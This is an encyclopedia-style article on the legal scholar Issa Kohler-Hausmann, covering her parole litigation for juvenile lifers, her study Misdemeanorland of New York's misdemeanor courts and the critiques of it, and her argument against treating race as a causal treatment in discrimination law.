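# Issa Kohler-Hausmann: Work on Criminal Courts, Discrimination and Causal Inference

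## Education, legal practice and appointment at Yale

Issa Kohler-Hausmann is an American lawyer and sociologist who teaches at Yale University. She brought together her empirical research on the New York City courts that deal with minor crime in the book *Misdemeanorland* (2018). In more theoretical work, she examines what discrimination is and whether the usual statistical and experimental tests for it measure the right thing. In a 2019 article, she argues that researchers cannot isolate the effect of race the way they isolate the effect of a drug. She has also practised law, much of it for people facing criminal charges or seeking parole.

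The minor crimes in the first body of work are mostly misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or jumping a subway turnstile. American law grades offences by their maximum punishment. In New York a felony can bring more than a year in state prison, while a misdemeanor carries at most about a year in a local jail. "Violations" such as disorderly conduct rank below misdemeanors and carry at most 15 days, and New York does not count them as crimes.

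Kohler-Hausmann studies these cases as a sociologist of law. Most legal scholarship is doctrinal, meaning it is about what the rules are and what they require. Sociologists of law study what police, prosecutors, judges and defendants do with the rules, and how contact with the law affects people. For example, a doctrinal scholar might ask whether a particular search was legal, while a sociologist might sit in a courtroom for a year and count how many cases reach a hearing about a search.

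### Degrees, practice and the Yale post

Justia's lawyer directory entry, *Issa Kohler-Hausmann*, lists a BA (2000) and an MA (2006) from Northwestern University, a JD from Yale Law School (2008), and a PhD in sociology from New York University (2014). The BA is less certain than the other degrees because a guest biography from the podcast company Legal Talk Network, *Issa Kohler-Hausmann*, names the University of Wisconsin–Madison as well as these three universities. The BA may have come from Wisconsin and only the MA from Northwestern, but the biography does not match degrees to universities, so it cannot confirm this.

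Kohler-Hausmann joined the New York bar in 2009. Before her Yale appointment, she worked in solo practice and as an associate at a small firm, Ilissa Brownstein & Associates, and held a research fellowship in law at Georgetown University. According to Legal Talk Network, her legal practice covered felony and misdemeanor defence, parole matters, and freedom-of-information lawsuits to make state agencies release records. She therefore defended people in the same kind of case she was writing about as a sociologist.

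She joined the Yale law faculty as an associate professor on 1 July 2014, the same year she received her doctorate. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2014) announced that she would teach a seminar on the sociology of law in her first year. It also listed criminal procedure, legal theory and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) among her interests.

The law firm Cravath (2019) still described Kohler-Hausmann as an associate professor of law in an announcement that September. Yale Law School's 2026–27 faculty list gives her title as "Professor of Law and Associate Professor of Sociology."

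### The parole cases

Kohler-Hausmann continued to practise law after moving to Yale. The best-documented part of this work concerns "juvenile lifers", people serving sentences with a maximum of life for crimes committed before turning 18.

In *A Realistic and Meaningful Opportunity for Release*, Bialek (2025) traces the Supreme Court decisions behind these cases. In 2005 the Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed under 18. It later barred life without parole for juveniles whose crime was not homicide. For homicide, it allowed that sentence only after the sentencing court had considered the defendant's youth, and only in the rare case where the crime reflected "irreparable corruption" rather than passing immaturity. It did not require the judge to make an express finding of such corruption. The Court based these decisions on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments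 and on research showing that adolescents are more impulsive than adults and that most grow out of crime.

Those decisions dealt with sentencing, but in New York the problem arose later, at parole. A murder conviction there carries an automatic maximum of life, and the judge sets only the minimum, as in "22 years to life". Once the minimum has passed, the state's Board of Parole decides whether to release the prisoner. If it refuses, the prisoner waits and applies again. If it refuses every time, the prisoner in effect serves life without parole, although no judge imposed that sentence. About 630 people in New York were serving life sentences for crimes committed between the ages of 13 and 17 when The Village Voice examined the problem in *Juvenile Offenders in New York Find Parole a Distant Hope* (2018).

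One of them was Dempsey Hawkins, who at 16 killed his 14-year-old former girlfriend and received 22 years to life. According to the summary of *Hawkins v. New York State Dept. of Corrections & Community Supervision* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan database, Hawkins was 54 by his March 2014 parole hearing and had served 36 years, 14 more than the minimum. The parole board had turned him down nine times since 2000. It denied him release again and ordered him to wait another 24 months.

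Hawkins then filed an Article 78 petition, which in New York asks a court to overturn a state agency's decision. He argued that the board had looked only at the crime and had ignored his very good disciplinary record, his plans for release, an outstanding deportation order and his age at the time of the killing. In May 2015 the trial judge agreed, finding the refusal "clearly based on personal opinions and the instant offense", and ordered a new hearing.

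The state appealed, and Kohler-Hausmann and Christopher Seeds represented Hawkins. In April 2016, in *Hawkins v. NYS Dept. of Corr*, the New York Appellate Division held that a person who committed a crime as a juvenile has a constitutional right not to serve a life sentence if the crime reflected transient immaturity. Because the board would decide whether Hawkins served life, it had to consider his youth, and neither the hearing transcript nor the written decision showed that it had. Two judges joined in a separate concurrence, and two others dissented in part.

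Hawkins won a new hearing. The board then released him, and the United States deported him to Britain in 2017. The ruling helped other prisoners less than his lawyers had hoped. "We thought that we had sort of won the issue," Kohler-Hausmann told The Village Voice. The board required commissioners to consider youth as a factor, but it kept its discretion over how much weight to give each factor and continued to give the most weight to the crime.

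The case of Carlos Flores shows how little a duty to "consider" something can require. At 17, Flores took part in the robbery of a bar in Queens, during which another robber shot and killed an off-duty police officer. He was sentenced to 21 years to life. In October 2017, more than a year after the *Hawkins* ruling, he went before the board for the tenth time. He had served 37 years, had earned a college degree, and had the lowest possible risk score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that the board used to predict how people will behave after release. The commissioners' written decision noted the degree, the score and his age at the time of the crime, so the board had formally considered his youth, but they refused to release him because doing so would "tend to deprecate the seriousness of the instant offense".

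In March 2018, Flores and another prisoner sued the parole commissioners in federal court. Kohler-Hausmann represented them with Avery Gilbert, who has worked with her on several of these matters, and a team from Cravath. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that parole decisions for juvenile lifers must be based on demonstrated maturity and rehabilitation. They also challenged the board's procedures. Three former commissioners wrote in support that only the lead commissioner at a hearing has the full file, and that this commissioner usually first sees it that morning and spends about twenty minutes on the interview. The acting attorney general responded for the state that Flores already had a meaningful chance at release.

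In September 2019 Judge Vincent Briccetti dismissed the suit's Sixth Amendment claims and all requests for an injunction, but allowed the plaintiffs to keep seeking a declaration under the Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Flores v. Stanford*, he found the claims plausible and said that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the Eighth Amendment. Some later press coverage wrongly treats the decision as a finding that New York's system is unconstitutional. In February 2023 Briccetti told the parties to discuss a settlement and declined, for the time being, to certify the case as a class action. By May they were in mediation.

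In 2025, the state corrections department proposed a rule that would make the parole board give "great weight" to the features of youth that can contribute to a crime, such as immaturity, an abusive home or a brain that is still developing. The department wrote that the rule would help to settle the *Flores* suit. WSHU's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier* (2025) includes objections to the rule. Rob Rolison, a Republican state senator, wrote that the policy "seeks to negate criminal culpability for violent offenders". The brother of a ten-year-old girl shot dead by a 15-year-old said that whoever takes a life should be ready to give up their own.

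Kohler-Hausmann replied to the first kind of objection that the judge has already dealt with the gravity of the crime, and that the board should not take "a second bite at the sentencing apple". She also argued that commissioners should read every parole criterion in light of the fact that a child committed the crime, rather than score the crime and the prisoner's age separately and add the scores. The two, she told WSHU, are "not two separate things". Similarly, in her writing on race, she denies that an analyst can separate race from the rest of a person's situation without changing what the rest means.

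The ACLU of Wisconsin filed a parallel suit with Kohler-Hausmann and Gilbert in April 2019, alleging that the state's parole commission had released fewer than six of more than 120 eligible juvenile lifers in 15 years. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the state without a trial. The judge rejected the idea that juvenile offenders differ from adult ones for parole purposes, and found no policy that stopped prisoners from asking the commission to consider their youth.

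Yet by the date of that ruling, 88 people from the group had left prison. Bialek cites this as a case where litigation "apparently catalyzed" change without an overhaul of the statute. That may well be right, since releases rose from fewer than six in 15 years to dozens in about three. But the first figure was an allegation in the plaintiffs' complaint, and nobody can observe what the commission would have done without the suit. Bialek is also not a distant observer, having thanked Kohler-Hausmann, among others, for help with the article.

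### The clinic and the book

In February 2026, the author's note to *Why equal protection can't be settled by biology and statistics* (Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, 2026), an essay on the Supreme Court, described two current projects. The first is the Civil Rights Advocacy Clinic at Yale Law School, a course in which students work on real cases under the supervision of practising lawyers. Kohler-Hausmann directs it with Gilbert, who is Clinical Lecturer in Law and Associate Research Scholar in Law at the school. The two lawyers began the parole suits as their own work, and the *Flores* plaintiffs sued through private counsel.

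The second project is a book about how law and social science conceptualise and measure discrimination. American law has two main concepts of discrimination, which require different evidence.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected status such as race or sex. In the textbook case, an employer rejects a Black applicant but would have hired a white applicant with the same record. The plaintiff has to present evidence of the employer's reason for the decision. Since employers rarely admit to a forbidden reason, plaintiffs usually rely on comparison, pointing to a similar person of another race who got the job or to a pattern across many decisions that the employer's stated reasons do not explain.

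A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if it was not adopted for a discriminatory reason. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men, and the company could not show that either requirement had much to do with performing the work. The Court held that the requirements violated federal employment discrimination law, whatever the company had intended.

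The arithmetic of an impact claim can be simple. If an employer's test passes 60 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.5. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The next question is whether the employer can justify the test.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so plaintiffs who bring constitutional claims must prove purposeful discrimination. Plaintiffs can rely on disparate impact only where a statute allows it, as in employment and housing. Other cases depend on the meaning of "because of". A statistician will naturally read those words as a question about cause and effect, namely whether the outcome would have been different if the person's race had been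 different and nothing else had changed. Kohler-Hausmann disputes that reading in her work on discrimination.

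## Misdemeanorland: a study of New York's lower criminal courts

New York City police made 65,000 misdemeanor arrests in 1980 and 251,000 in 2010. Much of the increase came from a policy, begun in the mid-1990s, of arresting people for minor offences on a large scale in the hope of preventing serious ones. As arrests rose, the share of misdemeanor cases ending in a criminal conviction fell from 44 per cent before the policy to about 20 per cent for most of the years that followed, and the share ending in dismissal rose from around 30 per cent to more than half. *Justice in Wonderland*, a review of Kohler-Hausmann's book in the Texas Law Review, presents this as a mystery, raising the question of whether the courts were letting most people go and so defeating the policy.

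In *Misdemeanorland*, Kohler-Hausmann argues that prosecutors and judges found ways to keep track of people and make demands on them without convicting them. The title is courthouse slang for the part of the system that handles cases less serious than felonies.

### Broken Windows policing

The policy takes its name from "Broken Windows", a 1982 article in The Atlantic by George Kelling and James Wilson. They proposed that when a city tolerates graffiti, littering and other small signs of disorder, people conclude that nobody is in control, and serious crime follows. William Bratton tried the idea as head of New York's transit police, then applied it across the city after Mayor Rudolph Giuliani made him police commissioner. Researchers still disagree about whether the policy reduced crime.

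Under Bratton's plan, police would act against minor offences more often and more formally. An officer who might once have told a noisy group to move along would now write a summons or, preferably, make an arrest that put someone's fingerprints into the state database. In a 2018 interview with the Center for Justice Innovation, a non-profit that develops alternatives to jail, Kohler-Hausmann said earlier accounts of the policy had missed this preference for formal records. The courts could later use those records to track people.

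Nobody seems to have planned for how the courts would handle the new cases. Arraignments (a defendant's first appearance before a judge) more than doubled between 1993 and 2009, and an arraignment judge could hear more than 100 cases in a day. The rate of criminal conviction fell by about half over roughly the same years, so the courts were probably producing about as many criminal convictions as before.

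The 20 per cent figure excludes convictions for violations, which are not crimes. *The High Stakes of Low-Level Criminal Justice*, a review of the book by the legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff (2019), gives the full range of outcomes. About 20 per cent of cases ended in a misdemeanor conviction and another 30 per cent in a conviction for a violation, mostly disorderly conduct, so about half ended in a conviction of some kind. Between 25 and 30 per cent ended in a conditional dismissal, and 12 to 15 per cent in an outright dismissal, most often because the prosecution had run out of time under the state's speedy-trial law. Prosecutors declined to prosecute 7 to 12 per cent of arrests.

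### The fieldwork and the two articles

Kohler-Hausmann spent more than three years observing courtrooms, interviewed defendants, lawyers and judges, and combined police, court and census records covering three decades. In court, she saw that many dismissals came with conditions, and that prosecutors and judges cared whether defendants met them. She therefore rejects the simpler explanation that overloaded courts threw out cases to reduce their workload, though the statistics alone would fit it.

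She developed the argument over two articles and a book. Her 2013 article in the American Journal of Sociology, "Misdemeanor Justice: Control without Conviction", described three techniques that courts use on people they do not convict. According to The Society Pages' *Misdemeanors as a Form of Social Control* (2015), these techniques let the system track and discipline people without prison, jail or parole. *Managerial Justice and Mass Misdemeanors*, published in the Stanford Law Review in 2014, added a general account of the aims of courts that work this way. The 2018 book has three chapters on the rise in arrests, the theory and the working conditions of court staff, followed by a chapter on each technique.

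### Managerial justice

Kohler-Hausmann argues that New York's misdemeanor courts have "largely abandoned" what she calls the adjudicative model, which is how most people picture criminal courts. Under that model, the court hears evidence about a particular act, decides whether the defendant committed it and sets a punishment. She says the misdemeanor courts now practise managerial justice, in which officials use the criminal process to sort and regulate people over time. Officials want to know what type of person the defendant is, and in particular whether the person is "governable", meaning likely to follow rules and tied to a job, a family or some other institution that keeps people in line.

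The change made practical sense. Fewer than 1 per cent of misdemeanor cases go to trial, as Chang notes in *How Courts Perpetuate Broken Windows*. At the height of the policy, the courts resolved about two-thirds of cases at arraignment, when the lawyers know little about what happened but have the defendant's record. Prosecutors may also have thought that a lifelong criminal record was too harsh for a minor offence. They still wanted to act on each case, and Kohler-Hausmann groups their methods into marking, procedural hassle and performance.

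Marking means creating official records about a person and consulting them later. A conviction is a mark, but so is an open case, a warrant for a missed court date or a note that someone dropped out of a treatment programme. Prosecutors' offers get tougher as marks accumulate. One prosecutor described the sequence as "first the ACD [conditional dismissal], then the violation, then the misdemeanor". The record can outweigh the evidence. A public defender told clients that disorderly conduct is "what they offer innocent people with records".

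Procedural hassle covers the burdens of being arrested and going to court. Defendants describe holding cells with rats and roaches, where one woman stood for seven hours because she would not sit on the bench. Later they have to miss shifts, arrange childcare and sit through long waits. In *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), Malcolm Feeley found that officials in a New Haven lower court regarded this trouble as enough punishment for a minor case. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that New York's officials also use it to learn about defendants, since a person who keeps coming back on time seems less of a risk. In one case, two women faced assault charges over a dispute with each other, and neither would testify. The prosecutor agreed when their lawyer asked whether the point of three months of appearances was "just to schlep them back".

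Performance is what defendants do to show that they are governable. A court may order a day of community service or a course of therapy, and defendants also volunteer evidence, such as a letter from an employer.

Two cases show how far performance and marks can displace the question of guilt. In the first, a man charged with jumping a turnstile came to court five times, until the speedy-trial limit forced a dismissal. The prosecutor did not mind, because "the guy showed up five times". In the second, police arrested a man called Malik for possessing marijuana and an illegal type of knife. The prosecutor admitted having no evidence on the marijuana and failed to show that the knife was illegal, but still insisted on a day of community service and a conditional dismissal, because Malik had earlier weapons convictions. If these courts worked mainly by adjudication, Malik should have been treated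 more leniently than the first man.

### From arrest to conditional dismissal

The disposition in Malik's case, an "adjournment in contemplation of dismissal" (ACD), is the clearest example of control without conviction. Another case in the book, which Natapoff retells, shows how a defendant gets offered an ACD.

Police charged a man with fare evasion for using a MetroCard reserved for people with disabilities. A defendant like him may wait in a cell until arraignment, or police may give him a ticket to appear in court at 9 a.m. He can wait there all day for one or two minutes before a judge, and if he leaves at lunchtime, the court issues a warrant.

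At arraignment the prosecutor makes an offer. In two boroughs the district attorney's office printed its standard offers on a sheet, arranged by charge and number of prior arrests. For a first arrest for petty theft, the usual offer was an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD) with either a day of community service or a course for shoplifters.

The man with the MetroCard brought a letter from his employer, a social-services agency, confirming that he accompanied disabled people on the subway and carried the card for that purpose. He said he had been helping a large group that day and had swiped his own card along with theirs. But he could not prove that he had not swiped the wrong one, so the prosecutor refused to dismiss the case and offered an ACD.

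A defendant who accepts an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD) goes home without pleading guilty. The case stays open, usually for six months, or up to a year if the charge involves marijuana. During that time anyone can find it in the state's online court database, and some employers suspend or turn away people with open cases. A new arrest or a missed condition can bring the case back to court and lead to a conviction. If nothing goes wrong, the court dismisses the case and seals the record.

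The mark may survive even then, because administrative errors often leave records unsealed. One prosecutor said that when she sees an old ACD, she "knows not to offer the ACD again". Some prosecutors now ask defendants to give up their right to sealing as part of the deal. So the man with the MetroCard could get a worse offer the next time police arrested him, even though no one had decided whether he dodged the fare.

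Kohler-Hausmann rejects critics' long-standing comparison of lower courts to an assembly line, because officials treat defendants differently according to their records and behaviour. Natapoff replies with scenes from the book, including one in which a judge grants ACDs to six defendants at once without any discussion. The two positions are closer than they appear, because a printed sheet of offers distinguishes between defendants but does so mechanically and leaves out most of what a trial would examine.

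### Natapoff's objections

Natapoff admires the book and accepts most of its description. Her first objection is that conventional punishment remains a large part of the system. Since 2000 New York has convicted roughly 100,000 people a year in these courts, counting violations. Even a disorderly conduct conviction can lead to jail time and the loss of a job or housing. About 15 per cent of convicted defendants are sentenced to "time served", meaning they have already been in jail. When a judge sets bail, 80 per cent of defendants cannot pay it, and the prospect of waiting in the Rikers Island jail pushes people to plead guilty.

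Kohler-Hausmann concedes some of this in the book, writing that the lower courts keep "some adjudicative traits" and that she does not claim the older model has vanished. Her stronger reply is that a conviction can itself be managerial. She describes a disorderly conduct plea as an all-purpose mark that usually has no connection to what the defendant did. This defends her claim about how officials decide cases, but it doesn't support the impression, which the phrase "control without conviction" can give, that most people leave these courts without a conviction.

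Kohler-Hausmann presents managerial justice as officials' adaptation to police decisions they did not make. The second objection, made by Natapoff, is that prosecutors could have refused many more of the cases. In Baltimore, which also policed minor offences heavily, police supervisors and prosecutors dropped 16 per cent of all arrests at the jail, and up to 25 per cent for some public-order offences. In New York, some prosecutors eventually did something similar. In 2012 the Bronx district attorney stopped pursuing trespass cases based solely on police reports, and in 2014 Brooklyn's cut back marijuana prosecutions. Natapoff argues that the low refusal rate elsewhere makes prosecutors "complicit in broken-windows policing".

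The book contains much of the evidence for this charge. Kohler-Hausmann describes an "institutional disposition to do something with these cases" and quotes a prosecutor who says, "we don't dismiss cases". She adds that police discard some arrests at the precinct, before prosecutors see them, so the true refusal rate may be higher than 7 to 12 per cent. That narrows the gap with Baltimore by an unknown amount, but it does not explain why prosecutors pursued people like Malik after the evidence against them had collapsed.

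Natapoff also explains the fall in convictions differently. New York gives every misdemeanor defendant a lawyer, which many American courts do not. Natapoff thinks prosecutors settled for less because defence lawyers stopped them from getting more, not because they decided, as Kohler-Hausmann argues, that small offences do not deserve a conviction. If so, the ACD is a product of the adversarial system that managerial justice has supposedly displaced.

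Her main example is a set of 54 marijuana cases from 2011 and 2012 in which clients of the Bronx Defenders, a public-defence organisation, wanted to contest the charges. With help from a large Manhattan law firm, 30 per cent won dismissal, about twice the usual rate. But those dismissals took nine months on average, and most of the other defendants accepted an ACD or pleaded guilty. *Justice in Wonderland* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the book. It argues that a good lawyer can add to the hassle, because contesting a case means more court dates, and that more lawyers may not help much. The Bronx cases support both readings. New York defendants also had lawyers before the 1990s, so defence work alone cannot explain why the conviction rate fell when it did. Lawyers combined with a caseload far too large to try might explain it, which is compatible with Kohler-Hausmann's account.

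Natapoff's third objection is that none of this is lenient. Kohler-Hausmann ends the book with two reactions, horror that the courts have stopped judging guilt and admiration for a humane and efficient response to minor crime, and agrees with both "in some respects". Natapoff thinks this is too generous to the system, because a state that arrests far more people than before should not get credit for punishing them less than it could have. She also considers the testing biased, since officials would assume that a wealthy white defendant was governable and see no need for a test.

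Kohler-Hausmann largely agrees on the first point. She told the Center for Justice Innovation that court programmes trade one form of control for another. In *Marked!*, Gruber (2014) had similarly asked whether New York's trafficking court would help women facing prostitution charges or just mark them in a new way. Kohler-Hausmann traces the bias to an earlier stage, when arrests are concentrated in poor, mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and writes that the inequality would remain even if courts applied the managerial model impartially. Natapoff's stronger claim is plausible but hard to test with the book's evidence, because so few wealthy people pass through these courts. The tests disadvantage the poor more directly, because someone who misses a court date for lack of a babysitter or subway fare looks ungovernable, whatever the official thinks of poor people.

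A practice can control people even if nobody adopted it for that purpose. A court backlog, for example, would produce repeated appearances even if no official wanted them. Kohler-Hausmann describes managerial justice as something that emerged from many practical decisions rather than from a plan, and says that officials sometimes impose marks and hassle on purpose and sometimes do not. When a defendant rejects a plea offer and the case drags on for six months, nobody may have intended to create a six-month mark, but a prosecutor can still use it later. The prosecutor in the assault case intended the hassle, while the one in the turnstile case found a meaning in it afterwards. The book establishes that both things happen, but not how often each does.

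### New York since the study

Kohler-Hausmann describes her subject as misdemeanor justice "in one jurisdiction", and New York is an unusual one. At the peak, its courts received close to 300,000 misdemeanor filings a year, compared with around 30,000 in Philadelphia at the height of that city's own street-stop policy. It is unclear whether a court with a tenth of the cases would develop the same practices.

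The city has also changed. Kohler-Hausmann's fieldwork ended in 2016, and some of her statistics stop in 2011. Misdemeanor arrests began to fall after 2010, following civil rights lawsuits and public protest, and the share of cases resolved at arraignment dropped from two-thirds to 55 per cent. In 2017 the city let police issue civil tickets for many petty offences that had brought a criminal summons. In 2018 Kohler-Hausmann doubted that the Broken Windows era was over, because police had fought to keep the option of a full arrest for the same conduct. In 2021 the state legalised adult possession of small amounts of marijuana, which had been a common route to an ACD.

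## Why Kohler-Hausmann rejects race as a causal treatment

Most of the people New York police arrest for misdemeanors are Black or Hispanic. Whether that makes the policing discriminatory depends partly on what discrimination is. Kohler-Hausmann seems to have been interested in that question for at least as long as she has studied the courts. In the acknowledgments of *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), a Northwestern University Law Review article, she thanks the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman for supporting her early work on the topic during her first year of law school. She later used New York's arrest records to work on the question.

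### The arrest data and the stop-and-frisk case

In *Detecting Discrimination In Policing*, a post on the legal blog Balkinization, Kohler-Hausmann (2015) reports that 46 per cent of New York's misdemeanor arrests in 2014 were of Black people, 34 per cent of Hispanic people and 14 per cent of white people. She also ranks police precincts by misdemeanor arrests relative to population. Only two of the top 20 were more than 30 per cent white, both in Midtown Manhattan, where few people live but many come to shop or sightsee.

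The usual answer is that police go where serious crime is. New York City gave this answer in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a federal lawsuit over police stopping and frisking people on the street. The city argued that the programme did not discriminate if the racial make-up of an area no longer predicted the number of stops after statistically controlling for crime, patrol strength, and social and economic conditions. According to Kohler-Hausmann, both sides assumed that the true effect of race was whatever remained after controls like these.

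In *Floyd*, race still predicted stops after the plaintiffs' expert controlled even for unemployment and vacant housing, which police probably did not consult when they assigned officers. The court accepted the finding in 2013. So Kohler-Hausmann had no complaint about the result, but she thought the same reasoning would fail plaintiffs in a more segregated city.

Her New York figures show how that could happen. Precincts that were at least 75 per cent Black or Hispanic had an average rate of violent felony complaints 2.6 times that of precincts that were at least 75 per cent white. None of the white precincts reached the average for the Black and Hispanic ones. An analyst will therefore struggle to find a mostly Black precinct and a mostly white one with the same amount of violence to compare. If the analyst also controls for poverty, schooling and health, the association with race may vanish.

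Kohler-Hausmann suggests that the analyst would at that point have isolated little more than the number of people with certain physical features. In her view, the poverty and violence come from the same history that made race important in America, and the state had a large part in that history.

A police chief could reply that officers have to go where the violence is, whoever lives there. That may be a good defence, but it is a claim about what police ought to respond to. Kohler-Hausmann wants courts to argue about such claims openly instead of treating them as a technical choice of variables.

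Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in *United States v. Lamar* (2015), in which defendants challenged federal sting operations that recruited people to rob nonexistent drug stash houses. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. The judge still refused to order the government to disclose how it chose its targets. Co-conspirators, not government informants, had recruited 76 of the 95, and the defendants could not identify a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and whom agents had then left alone. Government files would be an obvious place to look for such a person, but the defendants could not see them. Kohler-Hausmann uses the case to show how specific the demand for a white comparison can become.

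### What counts as a causal effect

These courts were reasoning, at least roughly, with what Kohler-Hausmann calls the counterfactual causal model of discrimination. It takes its idea of a cause from experiments. Suppose a patient recovers in three days with a drug and would have taken five days without it. The effect of the drug on that patient is the difference, two days. In general, the effect of a treatment $t$ on a unit $u$ (a person, a precinct, a firm) is

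$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome without it. Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes, because only one of them ever happens. Since nobody can observe both for the same patient, researchers usually give the drug to some people at random and compare the averages of the two groups.

In the counterfactual model of discrimination, race is the treatment. A Black driver has suffered discrimination if the officer wrote a ticket and would not have written one had the driver been white and otherwise the same.

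Many statisticians doubt that race can be a treatment, because nobody can change a person's race just before a traffic stop. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is the wrong objection because researchers can get around it. Her title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. He gets a free newspaper from a shop and $50,000 from a bank that asks for no collateral or identification. The sketch is a comic version of an audit study, in which researchers change the signal of race and record how people respond.

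### The argument of the 2019 article

Kohler-Hausmann starts from the model's requirement that a treatment change one thing about a unit and leave it otherwise the same unit, with the same past. Some questions cannot meet this requirement, such as how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro on inauguration day in January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump. We cannot hold everything before that day fixed, because Clinton could only have been inaugurated if the election had gone differently, and probably much else before it.

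She then adds constructivism about race, which she says most academics and judges claim to accept. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, not biology, divided people into races and turned certain physical features into marks of status. The category consists of social relations and meanings, and skin colour is a sign of it.

The two premises conflict. The analyst wants to change a person's race while holding fixed the person's neighbourhood, schooling, income and police record. But if constructivists are right, unequal access to good schools and unequal exposure to police are part of what race is. Holding them fixed leaves only the signs of race, as if race were a trait like freckles. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, language and culture.

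She concludes that discrimination cannot be the effect of race alone. An employer who refused to hire people with freckles would be irrational and unkind, but people would not amend a constitution to prevent it. The law singles out race because of the history and meanings that the model removes.

Kohler-Hausmann aims this argument at constructivists. She thinks people who hold a biological view of race have a worse problem, because their view gives no reason to treat racial discrimination as a special kind of wrong. That seems too quick, because someone could hold that ancestry determines who is Black and also that the history of slavery makes it especially wrong to treat people worse for being Black. The history would then explain why the law gives race special attention, but it would not be part of what race is.

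### Discrimination as a thick concept

If "because of race" does not refer to this kind of causal effect, it needs another meaning. Kohler-Hausmann builds one from two ideas in philosophy.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks discrimination is what Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The word "cowardly", for example, expresses disapproval of an act, as "bad" does, but also describes the act as giving way to fear. In her view, nobody can apply the concept of discrimination without knowing how a society ranks its groups and objecting to some part of that ranking.

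The second is the constitutive relation. When a spoon hits a wine glass and the glass breaks, the blow causes the break. The glass's fragility also explains the break, and that fragility consists in the glass's molecular structure. Kohler-Hausmann reads "because of race" as this second, constitutive kind of explanation. If a driver avoids a speeding ticket because of being white, the explanation is that being white in America includes a presumption of innocence and a claim to leniency.

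She illustrates both ideas with an imaginary island whose upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks. Other islanders step off the pavement when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could ask whether they would still do so if the person had no cape or stick but was otherwise unchanged. However, the islanders would then no longer see that person as a Royal. To recognise the behaviour as debasement rather than a sensible way to share a narrow pavement, the anthropologist has to know what being a Royal means there.

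On this account, people discriminate when it is morally wrong for them to rely on, or help keep in place, part of what makes up a social category. The definition leaves open two questions, which Kohler-Hausmann calls black boxes: what the social categories of a given society consist of, and what fairness requires of governments, employers and others, given those categories. She says answering them is a project for another paper or book. A judge who accepted her definition would need both answers before deciding a contested case, whereas a judge using the counterfactual test would at least know what evidence to look for.

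The account also blurs the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Lawyers often distinguish the two by asking whether an outcome was caused by race or by something merely correlated with it. If the correlated things are part of race, that question has no clear answer. Kohler-Hausmann allows that courts could separate the two on other grounds.

### The résumé study

Audit studies look like the best case for the counterfactual model, since the researcher controls what the decision-maker sees. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés, randomly giving them white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, or Black-sounding ones, such as Lakisha Washington. The résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback.

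Kohler-Hausmann accepts that a study like this can be strong evidence of discrimination. She can also accept that the names made the difference, just as she accepts that Murphy would have paid for the newspaper without the make-up. But she denies that the résumés describe applicants who are identical except for race.

Suppose both résumés list a high-school diploma. American cities have long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may assume that Lakisha's diploma is worth less. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school. But Lakisha would then be an unusual graduate of that school, and the employer might draw other conclusions about her. An integrated school might avoid both problems, but some cities have hardly any. So the researcher has to use knowledge of how race works to decide which applicants count as equal.

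In her view, people recognise the callback gap as discrimination because they already believe that employers should treat applicants with these credentials alike. She shows the role of this moral belief with a different audit, in which a man and a woman submit the same résumé and wear the same skirt when they apply for jobs. If employers turn the man away more often, his sex made a difference in the sense the model requires. People would still disagree about whether this was sex discrimination, because they disagree about what employers may expect men and women to wear.

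The skirt example is a good argument that a counterfactual difference is not enough for discrimination, but it does not show that discrimination can occur without one.

Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that audits suit cases like *Floyd*. New York's police department has about 36,000 officers, and its stops depended on where commanders sent officers and on the use of stop numbers to judge performance, so there was no single decision-maker to test. A researcher also couldn't hide a neighbourhood's racial make-up from the people deciding how to police it.

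### Perceived race as the treatment

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already tried to defend race as a treatment by redefining it as perceived race. Their unit is the decision-maker, such as a prosecutor or employer, and the treatment is perceiving someone as Black or white. A researcher can vary that perception, even if nobody can change the person's race. In a blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner dates the treatment to the moment the decision-maker first perceives the person.

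The timing also determines what an analyst can control for. Facts from before the first perception are fair controls, but later ones may be results of the treatment. In a 2015 case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the judge rejected an expert's analysis of 20,059 stop forms, partly because it omitted factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for that behaviour could hide discrimination, since an officer's hostility might have provoked the behaviour. Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges this use of the approach, but objects that it assumes a decision-maker can picture the same person twice, once as Black and once as white, with nothing else different.

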